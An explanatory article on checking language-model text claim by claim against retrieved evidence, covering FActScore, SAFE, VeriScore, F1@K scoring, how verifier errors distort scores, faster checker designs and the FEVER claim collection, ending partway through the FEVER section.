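# Checking generated text claim by claim against retrieved evidence

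## What it means to check a text claim by claim

Claim-by-claim checking measures how much of a text is accurate, and is sometimes used to correct it. The text usually comes from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A checker splits the text into short statements, searches reference material for passages relevant to each one, and judges whether those passages support it. The text's score is the share of its statements that are supported.

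### Why one verdict per answer is not enough

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check every piece of information against the English Wikipedia. The average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. A biography had about eight sentences and 35 pieces. Few texts of that length would be entirely supported, so a single true-or-false verdict would give good and bad biographies the same result. Min and colleagues give the example of two biographies, one with two thirds of its facts supported and one with a tenth, which would both score zero under an all-or-nothing rule. They doubt that an extra label for "partly supported" would help much, since annotators may not agree on what it covers.

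The problem gets worse as answers get longer. If a model gets each claim wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, an answer of *n* claims is free of error with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of 2% and 35 claims per answer, the model would score 98% when graded by claim, but about 50% when an answer counts as correct only if every claim is.

Some developers publish error rates both by claim and by answer. For four models, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gives the share of incorrect claims and the share of answers with at least one major error. The figures were 4.5% and 4.8% for GPT-5-thinking, 12.7% and 22.0% for the older o3, and 12.9% and 20.6% for GPT-4o. o3 therefore did slightly better than GPT-4o by claim but worse by answer. GPT-5-thinking made about seven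 and a half claims per answer. If its errors were independent, roughly 29% of its answers would have contained a mistake, which suggests that most of its errors were minor or clustered in a few answers. For the later GPT-5.2 Thinking, the news site Aigazine reports error rates of 0.8% by claim and 5.8% by answer. OpenAI has continued to report errors by claim. In May 2026, according to Signal and Syntax (2026), it announced an update to its default model with a 52.5% drop in "hallucinated" (invented) claims on high-stakes prompts.

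### The terms

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) includes an example passage about the musician George Harrison, which is useful here for defining terms. According to the passage, Harrison was born on 25 February 1943, was the lead guitarist of the Beatles, and released his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, in November 1968. Suppose a model has written: "George Harrison, the Beatles' lead guitarist, was 25 when his first solo album, which he recorded in Bombay, came out in 1969."

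| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that could be true or false | The model's whole sentence |
| Atomic claim | A short claim carrying one piece of information | "George Harrison was the Beatles' lead guitarist." |
| Knowledge source | The body of text against which a checker compares claims | Wikipedia |
| Evidence | The passages that the checker retrieves from the knowledge source for a given claim | The passage about Harrison |
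| Entailment | The relation in which a reader who accepts one text has to accept the other | Whoever accepts the passage has to accept "Harrison released an album in 1968." |
| Verifier | The model or person that judges whether the evidence supports the claim | A second language model that reads the passage and the claim |
| Supported | The evidence entails the claim | "Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out." |
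| Refuted | The evidence rules the claim out | "Harrison's first solo album came out in 1969." |
| Not enough information | The evidence does neither | "Harrison recorded his first solo album in Bombay." |

Splitting a text into claims (decomposition) usually means rewriting it too. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is. Rashkin and colleagues point out that even "George Harrison was 25 years old" is incomplete, because it does not specify when this was true. Decontextualization means adding the missing information so that a reader can understand the claim without the surrounding text.

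Entailment here is looser than in logic. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the record of a competition between programs, defines it by what people would typically infer. For example, "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" entails "Peugeot manufactures cars", but not the reverse. The inference only has to be very probable. The organizers accepted that a report of an airport shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal entails that he died in 1993, although he could in theory have died of his wounds the following year.

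Readers also use their own knowledge to check claims, so a verifier needs a rule for how much is allowed. To confirm from three running times that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, a reader has to add them and know which films make up the trilogy. The *Textual Entailment Search Pilot Task Guidelines* (2009), from the US standards institute NIST, state that the text and background knowledge together may entail a claim, but background knowledge alone may not. In one of their examples, the sentence "The trial is expected to start on December 16" does not entail that the novelist Orhan Pamuk went to court that day, even though another document in the collection confirms that the trial began then.

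Some statements do not fit the scheme. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, mention "I woke up at 7 am today", for which nobody can collect evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful", which is a matter of taste. Others are factual but depend on a definition. When a British chancellor said that real household disposable income was rising, Channel 4 journalists called the claim half true because the answer depended on which quarters they compared.

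Many checkers merge "refuted" and "not enough information" into one verdict, "not supported", which makes a low score easy to misread. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, an assistant built on web search. Thirteen contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were claims that the annotators would have expected to find on the relevant page but did not, such as the claim that the actress Julia Faye had a role in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. A claim's absence from the page is a reason to doubt it, but a weaker one than a contradiction.

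### Truth, support, attribution and consistency

Four properties of a claim are easy to confuse:

- A claim is **true** if the world is as the claim describes it, whatever anyone has written.
- It is **supported** by a given source if that source entails it. Another source may not.
- It is **attributed** to a cited source if the text points to that source and the source supports the claim. Rashkin and colleagues test this by asking whether a reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the cited passage and s the claim.
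- It is **consistent** with a supplied document if the document that someone handed to the model, such as an article to summarize, bears it out. Research on summarization often calls this faithfulness.

In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, gave an answer that had, or could have had, three of these properties but was not true. When asked how many rocks to eat, it said that geologists at UC Berkeley recommend at least one small rock a day. It cited the website ResFrac, which had copied the text from the satirical paper The Onion (The Journal, 2024). The ResFrac page supports the claim, and the summary cited that page, so the attribution holds. If a user had pasted in the article and asked for a summary, the sentence would also have been consistent with it. A checker that used a medical reference work would probably have found no support. Google's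 *AI Overviews*, the company's account of the episode, attributes the error partly to a "data void": hardly any serious web pages deal with the question, so a search could find little except the joke. The claim about Pamuk's day in court is the opposite case, true but not supported by the sentence offered as evidence.

A citation alone does not establish attribution in this sense. Min and colleagues found that 36.0% of the supported sentences in PerplexityAI's biographies had citations, as did 37.6% of the unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation was almost no help in judging whether a sentence was supported.

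Most research on checkers measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because the systems often do not assess the evidence itself. Min and colleagues judge claims against a source that users consider reliable, and Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to a separate measure. Measuring support is sensible because it gives annotators a question they can answer. Two freelancers working on the same ChatGPT biographies agreed on 90% of the labels. However, every error and gap in the knowledge source carries over into the score. In one of the 30 cases above, Wikipedia contradicted itself about how many awards a director had won for a film.

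Even a sound source may not support the conclusion a text draws from it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, give the example of a diagnosis that cites a real shadow on a chest X-ray but names the wrong disease. They rank eight kinds of check by how hard they are to fool, and put comparison with sources fourth, below formal proof, executable tests and physical experiment.

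### Precision and recall

Factual precision is the share of a text's claims that are supported. The Harrison sentence contains four atomic claims, two of which are supported, so its precision is 50%. Factual recall is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that appear in the text. FActScore, introduced by Min and colleagues, is the average precision of a model's answers and does not measure recall.

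Short, cautious answers score well on precision. Min and colleagues found that precision fell as a biography went on, probably because models open with widely repeated facts such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. A model that stops after two sentences therefore raises its precision. Refusing helps too, since the score excludes prompts that the model declines, and ChatGPT declined 14% of them. An answer with high precision can still omit the main point. One generated biography of Mary I of England has high precision and recounts her exclusion from the succession, but omits how she regained her place and became queen.

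Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small models from 2023, both scored about 40% on precision. But Alpaca wrote about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna 46, so Alpaca produced roughly 7 supported claims and Vicuna 18. Precision doesn't reflect this difference. OpenAI's chart avoids the problem by also counting correct claims per answer. It shows that GPT-5-main made fewer errors than GPT-4o, but also fewer correct claims (5.9 against 6.8). A count of correct claims doesn't measure recall, because it doesn't take into account which facts the question called for.

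Measuring recall requires a list of what belongs in the answer, and people do not agree on one. Nenkova and Passonneau met this problem when they scored summaries of news stories in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004). They collected several human summaries of the same articles, split them into "content units" no bigger than a clause, and weighted each unit by the number of summaries that contained it. Of four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, all four included the accusation against two Libyans, and three included the date of the indictment, 1991. The list kept growing as they added summaries, from 34–40 units with four to about 60 with ten.

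### Where the method comes from

Checking a text piece by piece began in magazine offices. *Time* hired its first checker, Nancy Ford, in 1923 (Fabry, 2017, *Here's How the First Fact-Checkers Were Able to Do Their Jobs*). Under a 1927 memo, checkers put a red dot over each word they had confirmed in an authoritative source, such as a reference book, and a black dot over each word they had confirmed in a newspaper. A green dot marked words they could not check or accepted on the author's authority. By the early 1940s, the head of research, Patricia Divver, was also teaching checkers to ask whether the separate facts made sense together, which a claim-by-claim score does not measure. Publicly rating politicians' statements came much later. *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism* (Graves and Amazeen, 2019) traces the rise of this practice to American outlets such as FactCheck.org,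 founded in 2003, and PolitiFact, founded in 2007.

The atomic claim and the test of support came from research on language processing. Min and colleagues modeled their atomic fact on Nenkova and Passonneau's content unit, and the entailment competition of 2005 already included a paper on "atomic propositions". NIST combined the two ideas in 2009 by turning content units into claims and asking programs to find every sentence in ten news reports that entailed them. *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues, records that the entailment competition's organizers had also introduced a three-way verdict by then. In *Fact Checking*, Vlachos and Riedel (2014) then recast the journalists' work as a task for computers in four stages: extract the statements, turn them into questions, find answers in relevant sources, and reach a verdict. They noted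 that the main difference from entailment is that the program isn't given the evidence. They also found that much of public debate didn't fit the task. They kept 106 of 221 statements that journalists had checked, and those they dropped included statements about causes and about the future.

### How researchers test checkers

A checker can fail at any step, and different kinds of study reveal different failures. Labelled collections such as FEVER contain claims that people wrote or gathered, each with a recorded verdict and evidence. They measure how often a verifier reaches the human verdict on claims of that kind, which may be simpler than the claims in a model's answer. Other studies use generated text and can show whether a checker's scores follow those of human judges, though the two sets of scores may agree on average and still differ on many individual claims.

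In controlled experiments, researchers change one step, such as how finely the checker splits the text, and hold the others fixed to find out why a score changes. Adversarial experiments, which use texts written to mislead the checker, show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. Revision experiments, such as those with the system RARR, test whether the verdicts are good enough to use in correcting a text. Audits of search engines and research assistants measure how often unsupported statements reach users, but auditors who cannot see inside the product can seldom establish the cause. In training experiments, researchers train a model to raise the score and examine what else changes, such as the length of its answers.

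Most of these designs assume that some source can settle the claim. There may be no such source for a forecast, a private experience or a new research result, and then the only verdict that retrieved evidence can support is "not enough information".

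## How a text is split, checked and scored

A checker works in up to six steps: splitting the text, rewriting the claims, selecting those worth checking, finding evidence, reaching verdicts and computing the score. Most current designs descend from three checkers. Min and colleagues built FActScore to check biographies against Wikipedia. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues released SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which checks text on other subjects by searching Google. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also searches the web but checks only statements that a source could in principle confirm.

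| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | One sentence at a time, without context | FActScore's instructions plus a short task description | One sentence at a time, with the question and neighboring sentences in view |
| Rewriting | None | A separate model call for each claim | Part of the splitting step |
| Selection | Human annotators drop irrelevant facts; the automatic version keeps everything | A separate relevance check for each claim | The splitting step extracts only verifiable claims |
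| Evidence | Passages from Wikipedia | Up to five Google searches per claim | One Google search per claim, up to ten results |
| Verdict | Supported or not | Supported or not | Supported or not |
| Score | Precision | F1@K, with K chosen in advance | F1@K, with K set to the median number of claims for that kind of task |

### Splitting and rewriting

FActScore prompts a language model to list the separate facts in a single sentence. The model isn't given the rest of the text, so pronouns remain in the extracted facts, as in "His notable film credits include The Game," from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. This does no harm in FActScore, because the program is already set to check the claim against that person's Wikipedia article. SAFE uses a search engine, where "his" wouldn't identify the person, so it needs an extra model call for every claim to replace vague references.

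VeriScore splits text into claims and rewrites them in a single model call. The model receives one marked sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, preceded by the user's question if there was one. It extracts claims only from the marked sentence and uses the rest to fill in names, dates and places. Checkers differ in what they fill in. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) note in *TriQua* that SAFE focuses on pronouns and phrases such as "the film", while VeriScore focuses on time and place. Molecular Facts and DnDScore are designed to distinguish people or things that share a name while adding as few words as possible.

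The checkers also define a claim differently. FActScore counts each single piece of information as a claim, while VeriScore counts a single event or state with all the details needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." is therefore one claim under VeriScore's definition and three under FActScore's. Song and colleagues call VeriScore's definition a working one and give an example it does not settle: Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without confirming that one solidified the other. Such sentences are rare in biographies but common in explanations. Claims from FActScore's biographies averaged 7 words, and claims from GPT-4's answers to questions on the Reddit forum ELI5 ("explain like I'm five")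 averaged 12.

Splitting too finely also causes trouble. From a text about Longwood House, SAFE extracted four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the last claim is true, so are the other three, and the text earns four points for one fact. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from a 19-sentence answer and found problems with 39. Some were repetitions, such as "A priori knowledge is justified using reason" and the same sentence with "logic" in place of "reason". Others meant nothing on their own, such as "The implications are significant." One answer is too few to estimate how often this happens, but the three annotators hired by Song and colleagues also complained of overlapping and trivial claims. They preferred VeriScore's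 lists to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

### One sentence, four scores

The choice of unit can change a score even when every verdict is correct. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" is right about her birth but wrong about the prize. Curie won the physics prize in 1903, and her 1911 prize was for chemistry.

Keeping the prize and the year together gives three claims: Curie was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, and she won the physics prize in 1911. Only the first two are supported, so the sentence scores two out of three. If the checker instead splits the third claim into "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911", both new claims are true and the sentence scores four out of four. The checker misses the error because the original sentence was about one prize, but the two new claims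 can be true of different prizes. Better evidence would not help, since the verifier has judged both claims correctly.

Keeping more details together has the opposite problem. Under VeriScore's definition the birth is one event and the prize another, so the sentence contains two claims and scores 50%. The wrong year makes the whole prize claim count as false. Liu and colleagues designed TriQua to avoid both problems. It records a core statement (subject, relation, object) and attaches details such as dates to it as "qualifiers". The verifier sees the whole structure but marks which part is wrong. The core counts as one unit, and so does each qualifier. The Curie sentence would give two cores (born in Warsaw, won the physics prize) and two years, one of them wrong. A verifier could instead mark "Physics" as the error, since she did win a prize in 1911, but the count would be the same.

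| How the checker splits the sentence | Units | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each event with all its details | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Birthplace and birth year apart, prize and year together | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Core statements with qualifiers | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prize and year apart | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Only the last of these is plainly wrong, because it hides the error. The other three reflect different views of how much a wrong date should lower the score. A score of 67% therefore means little without the splitting rule, and two models' scores are comparable only if the same splitter processed both sets of answers.

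### Choosing what to check

SAFE asks a language model whether each claim is relevant to the question. Wei and colleagues justified this step with the example of an answer about the Eiffel Tower that mentions that the Nile is in Egypt. Song and colleagues applied the check to five texts with 211 claims. It removed 11% of them, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. For example, when a user asked what beautifully decorated castles looked like inside and the answer pointed to Castello Maniace in Siracusa, the check removed the castle's construction dates. The other removed items were tautologies or not claims at all, and a better splitter would not have produced them.

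VeriScore leaves out opinions, advice, fiction and personal experience, and keeps everything else without checking its relevance. The number of claims therefore depends heavily on the kind of text. GPT-4's responses yielded 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence for short stories, 0.92 for ordinary chatbot requests and 2.31 for continuations of nonfiction books. For a story, the score is based on a handful of claims that the splitter may have extracted by mistake.

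Without a relevance check, a model gets credit for padding its answer with true statements that have nothing to do with the question. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared several models using VeriScore and found that filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every model that answered at length. However, SAFE's relevance filter also discards good claims.

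### Finding evidence

FActScore's search is the easiest, because it looks for the best-matching passages in a source that has an article on the person. SAFE searches the whole web, with a language model that writes a query, reads the results and writes another, up to five times. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, count as many as 13 calls for one relevant claim: two to rewrite it and test its relevance, five to write queries, five searches and one verdict. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), long responses usually contain hundreds of atomic facts. At 13 calls each, 200 facts would take 2,600 calls.

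VeriScore uses the claim itself as the Google query, so it doesn't need separate calls to write queries. It keeps the title, link and snippet (the short extract shown on the results page) of up to ten results. For a sample of claims, annotators found that the first result confirmed or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time, while the last result did so 13.3% of the time.

Snippets may be too short to settle a claim. Wan and colleagues found that they averaged about 24 words and often broke off mid-sentence, while the full web pages that their own checker downloads averaged 7,054 words. They argue that snippets force verifiers into inconclusive verdicts even when the answer is available online. A small test by Song and colleagues suggests that full pages would settle only some of these claims. They took 15 claims that annotators had found inconclusive and read the complete pages. A notice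 at the bottom of a page settled one claim, that Google maintains the programming framework Angular. Two claims were too vague to check. For the other 12, further searching produced only one piece of weak contrary evidence.

Some claims fail because no single page connects their parts. GPT-4o wrote that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. None of the search results mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, and Song and colleagues found nothing for or against the claim after an extensive search. Rejecting the claim is correct under the verifier's rules, although nobody has shown that it is false.

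### Reaching a verdict

FActScore's basic automatic version gives a language model the retrieved passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?", and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two words. A stricter version adds a test in which a second model predicts each word of the claim from stored text. The claim counts as supported only if it passes both tests.

VeriScore checks a claim part by part. In the sentence about Huang, the parts are the founding of NVIDIA, the year and the place. The verdict is "supported" if the search results confirm every part and contradict none. It is "contradicted" if they contradict at least one part and nothing supports that part. Otherwise it is "inconclusive", either because there is no evidence either way for some part or because the results conflict.

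Song and colleagues had people apply these rules to 320 claims, who judged 176 supported, 9 contradicted, 128 without enough evidence and 7 with conflicting evidence. Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged every category except "supported" into one verdict. Of the 144 claims in this sample that VeriScore would count against a model, the evidence contradicted only 9 and was insufficient or conflicting for the other 135.

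### FActScore's formula and its assumptions

Let *A* be the list of atomic claims in an answer *y*, and *C* the knowledge source. FActScore gives the answer the score

*f*(*y*) = (1 / |*A*|) × Σ<sub>*a* ∈ *A*</sub> 1[*C* supports *a*],

where |*A*| is the number of claims and the bracket equals 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts that it answers. Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the formula.

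The score's first assumption is that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim. The paper uses biographies because dates, jobs and nationalities come close to meeting this condition. It advises against using the score for debatable or nuanced statements, which rules out much of what people ask chatbots about.

The formula also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong drug dose. For this reason, *VetScore* (2026), a checker for veterinary advice, weights claims by risk. A fact's weight also depends on how many claims it is split into, so splitting the Longwood House fact into four claims gives it four times the weight of a fact left whole. Averaging over answers adds another weighting, since a claim in a short answer counts for more than a claim in a long one. If 5 of 5 claims are supported in one answer and 20 of 40 in another,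 the model's FActScore is 75%, although only 25 of its 45 claims (56%) are supported.

Finally, the passages in the source must not conflict or overlap. Wikipedia is reasonably consistent about people, but the open web is less so, and a checker that searches it needs a rule for handling conflicting passages. VeriScore counts a conflict as "not supported", so a false page that contradicts a true claim can lower the score. Conflicts affected only 7 of the 320 claims above, but that sample did not focus on disputed subjects.

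### F1@K: rewarding length as well as precision

SAFE and VeriScore use F1@K to offset the advantage that precision gives to short answers. Suppose an answer contains *T* claims, of which *S* are supported. Then

- precision is *P* = *S*/*T*,
- recall is *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), where *K* is the number of supported claims that earns full marks, and
- F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), the harmonic mean of the two, or 0 if no claim is supported.

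With *S* = 40, *T* = 50 and *K* = 64, precision is 0.80, recall is 40/64 = 0.625, and F1@K is about 0.70.

When *S* is at most *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*T* + *K*). Adding one more claim then raises the expected score if the chance that the claim is supported exceeds *S*/(*T* + *K*). In the example, that threshold is 40/114, or 35%, so a model could raise its expected score by adding claims that are more likely to be unsupported than supported. Under precision alone, a new claim would need a better than 80% chance of being supported. Once *S* exceeds *K*, recall stays at 1 and only precision affects the score.

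This explains two seemingly contradictory complaints about F1@K. Song and colleagues observe that it favors longer outputs and penalizes short, direct answers, which is true below *K*. Wan and colleagues object that it does not penalize overlong answers, which is true above *K*.

The score therefore depends heavily on *K*. *HalluLens* (2025) lists GPT-4 Turbo's scores on LongFact, the question set that Wei and colleagues released with SAFE, as 95.0 with *K* = 64 and 66.4 with *K* = 178. VeriScore sets *K* to the median number of claims that the tested models produce on each kind of task, which was 32 for LongFact and 11 for everyday chatbot requests. Adding a few wordier models to the comparison could raise the median and lower the scores of all the other models without any change in their answers.

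Researchers compute the measure in different ways. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) takes the median number of supported claims instead of all claims. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives recall as min(*T*/*K*, 1), which counts unsupported claims too. With this formula, the example answer would have a recall of 0.78 and a score of 0.79 instead of 0.70. Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of evidence source, *K* and judge model each changed scores more than any of the training methods they compared.

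The name "recall" also overstates what *R* measures, since *R* only counts supported claims and ignores which facts the question called for. Wan and colleagues replace *K* with *K*′, the number of claims that human annotators found in the particular answer, and define recall as 2/(1 + *e*<sup>γ|*S* − *K*′|</sup>), where γ sets how fast the score falls. Extracting too many claims now lowers the score as much as extracting too few. This is useful for testing a checker, because it exposes repeated and missing claims. It is an odd measure of answers, though, because an answer with two claims, both true, has *S* = *K*′ = 2 and gets a perfect score however much it leaves out.

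### Designs that save searches or search more deeply

VeriScore takes about 100 seconds per answer. In a typical case that Rajendhran and colleagues describe, it makes 14 calls to extract 23 claims from 14 sentences, then 23 searches and 23 calls for verdicts, or 60 calls in all. Their checker, VeriFastScore, searches before it extracts claims. It uses each sentence, unchanged, as a search query and pools the snippets, about 186 per answer. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then takes the answer and the pooled snippets and outputs all the claims with their verdicts in one pass. The researchers trained this model on claims and verdicts produced by VeriScore.

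They report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast overall. The average times they list, 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, give a ratio of 4.5, so the 6.6 may be an average of the ratios for individual answers. VeriFastScore's scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This measures how well it imitates VeriScore, including any mistakes in VeriScore's labels. Because VeriFastScore searches before splitting the text, a sentence that begins "She won it again" makes a poor query, and they acknowledge that vague sentences bring in irrelevant or insufficient evidence.

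FaStFact, a checker by Wan and colleagues, saves effort by searching for evidence on only some claims. A model reads a chunk of many sentences, extracts the claims, and gives each one a label from memory: supported, non-supported, irrelevant, or one of three uncertain labels. If the label is definite and the model gives it a high enough probability, the claim skips the search. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which used FaStFact to check summaries, set this threshold at 0.995. For the other claims, the program downloads whole web pages and gives a verifier the passages that best match each claim. The verifier can label a claim unverifiable, which removes it from the count and corrects a mistake made in the first step.

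With the same underlying model, FaStFact used an average of 5,615 tokens (word fragments) per answer, VeriScore 22,848 and SAFE 49,622. The number of extracted claims came closest to the human count when chunks had 28 or more sentences, which for most answers in the test meant nearly the whole text. A model given the whole answer can more easily avoid extracting the same fact from both the introduction and the conclusion.

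EAVer, Zheng and colleagues' checker, also shares evidence between claims. A model lists the claims, marks its confidence in each as high, medium or low, and groups those about the same person or thing. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it judges them all without searching. Otherwise it runs a search for the group, writes a short memo on what it found, and uses the memo to judge every claim in the group. Zheng and colleagues taught this routine to small models with 1,447 worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.8, which could see the correct labels.

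The best version of EAVer made an average of 3.1 searches per answer. In the same tests, VeriFastScore made 15.6, VeriScore 19.2, FActScore (run with web search) 35.9 and SAFE 106.9. EAVer makes fewer searches partly because it rarely fetches the same pages again. In an earlier comparison, between 23.5% and 66.5% of the links that the older checkers retrieved for an answer were repeats, compared with 0.3% for EAVer.

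Confidence is an imperfect guide to when a search is needed. EAVer judged 85.1% of its high-confidence claims correctly, 67.3% of its medium-confidence claims and 80.4% of its low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suspect that medium-confidence claims are deceptively familiar. They give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". The relevant pages mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, so the year is easy to misread. Low-confidence claims often contain rare names that make the right page easy to find. Skipping searches did not seem to reduce accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues removed the confidence test, searches rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per answer on one collection, and accuracy fell slightly.

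If FaStFact or EAVer accepts a claim without searching, the "supported" verdict rests on the verifier's memory rather than a retrieved passage, so there is no source to show the user. If the verifier and the model that wrote the answer learned the same falsehood from similar training data, the claim may pass without a search.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reserves splitting and extra checking for harder sentences. The program draws a graph of each sentence, with people, places, dates and other items as points and the stated connections as lines. If all the points are linked and no two are more than three steps apart, a verifier judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it judges each connection separately, using the full sentence as context, and counts the sentence as refuted if any connection is refuted. Where evidence is missing, the program writes a new claim about the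 unresolved part and searches again.

The Curie sentence would probably count as simple. A verifier given the whole sentence could detect that the prize and the year do not match, an error that is missed when they are checked separately. But the sentence would get a single verdict, "refuted", and no credit for the correct birthplace and birth year. Judging whole sentences brings back, on a smaller scale, the all-or-nothing scoring that Min and colleagues set out to avoid.

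### What verifier errors do to a score

Even with a perfect split, a verifier makes two kinds of mistake: it rejects some true claims and accepts some false ones. Assume for simplicity that the evidence is complete, so that every true claim deserves the verdict "supported". Let *t* be the share of claims that are true, *a* the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, and *r* the share of false claims that it rejects. The measured score is, on average,

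*m* = *at* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *t*).

If the verifier accepts 90% of true claims (*a*) and rejects 80% of false ones (*r*), a text in which 90% of claims are true scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 83%. A text in which half are true scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 55%. The score is too low for the first text and too high for the second, and the two errors cancel only when two thirds of the claims are true. The 40-point difference between the texts shrinks to 28 points because the formula multiplies every difference by *a* + *r* − 1, here 0.7.

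Existing checkers may accept a larger share of unsupported claims than the 20% in the example. Zheng and colleagues measured how often each checker accepted claims that human annotators had labelled unsupported. The rates ranged from 35.9% for EAVer to 65.6% for SAFE, with VeriScore at 50.3%. The last column below shows the effect of a 50% rate, still assuming that the verifier accepts 90% of true claims.

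| True share | Measured if the verifier rejects 80% of false claims | Measured if it rejects 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 86% |
| 50% | 55% | 70% |
| Difference | 28 points | 16 points |

If *a* and *r* are known, solving for *t* corrects the distortion: *t* = (measured score − (1 − *r*)) / (*a* + *r* − 1). The correction is only as accurate as the values used for the two rates. For example, a measured 55% corresponds to a true share of 50% if the verifier rejects 80% of false claims, but 42% if it rejects 70%.

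The error rates also have to be the same for every text in a comparison, and the results of Min and colleagues suggest they are not. Human annotators gave InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, a FActScore of 42.5% and ChatGPT 58.3%, a difference of 15.8 points. An automatic version that used ChatGPT as the verifier gave 47.6% and 65.1%, a difference of 17.5 points. Constant error rates can only shrink a difference, so unless chance explains the increase, the verifier's error rates differed between the two models' texts.

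If a verifier's error rates differ between models, its scores can rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose it accepts 90% of the true claims from both model A and model B. If 70% of A's claims are true and the verifier rejects 80% of the false ones, it accepts 69% of A's claims overall, which is A's score. Only 60% of B's claims are true, but B's errors are more plausible and the verifier rejects just 40% of them, so B scores 78% and appears more accurate. Averaging over more answers does not help, because the error does not cancel out.

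The problem is worse when a whole answer must pass, for example before a company shows it to a customer. If the verifier accepts each true claim with probability 0.9 and its errors are independent, ten true claims all pass with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. A biography with 35 true claims would pass 2.5% of the time. For nine out of ten such biographies to pass, the verifier would have to accept 99.7% of true claims. The strict rule does catch errors, but largely because it rejects most answers of this length, even when every claim is true. With one false claim among ten, and a verifier that rejects 80% of false claims, the answer passes about 8% of the time.

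Calculations like these show how much distortion given error rates cause, but the rates themselves have to be measured on text of the same kind. The calculations also leave out errors in splitting, such as the one that gave the Curie sentence full marks. The figure of 35% assumes that the verifier's errors are independent, which the calculation of average scores did not. If we know only that the verifier accepts each true claim 90% of the time, the chance that it accepts all ten could be anything from 0 to 90%. It would be 90% if the verifier always accepted or rejected all ten together, and 0 if it always rejected exactly one. Real errors probably cluster to some degree, since claims about the same person often depend on the same page. A checker such as EAVer, which judges a whole group of claims from one memo, is likely to make them cluster more.

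## Collections of claims labelled by people: FEVER and its successors

To measure how often a verifier errs, researchers need claims whose correct verdicts they already know. The best-studied collection of such claims is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), introduced by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues in 2018. Fifty annotators wrote its 185,445 short claims and labelled them against Wikipedia, which FActScore later used as its source too. An earlier collection, built by Vlachos and Riedel in 2014, contained 106 claims.

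### Writing and labelling the claims

Each annotator received one sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims about the page's subject, each with a single piece of information. Annotators could also draw on the opening sentences of linked pages, because paraphrases of the original sentence would have been too easy to check. For example, an annotator could combine a list of India's neighbors with the opening of the page on China to write that India borders the world's most populous country.

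The annotators then altered their claims in six ways, which the guidelines illustrate with "Barack Obama toured the UK":

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. |
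| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. |

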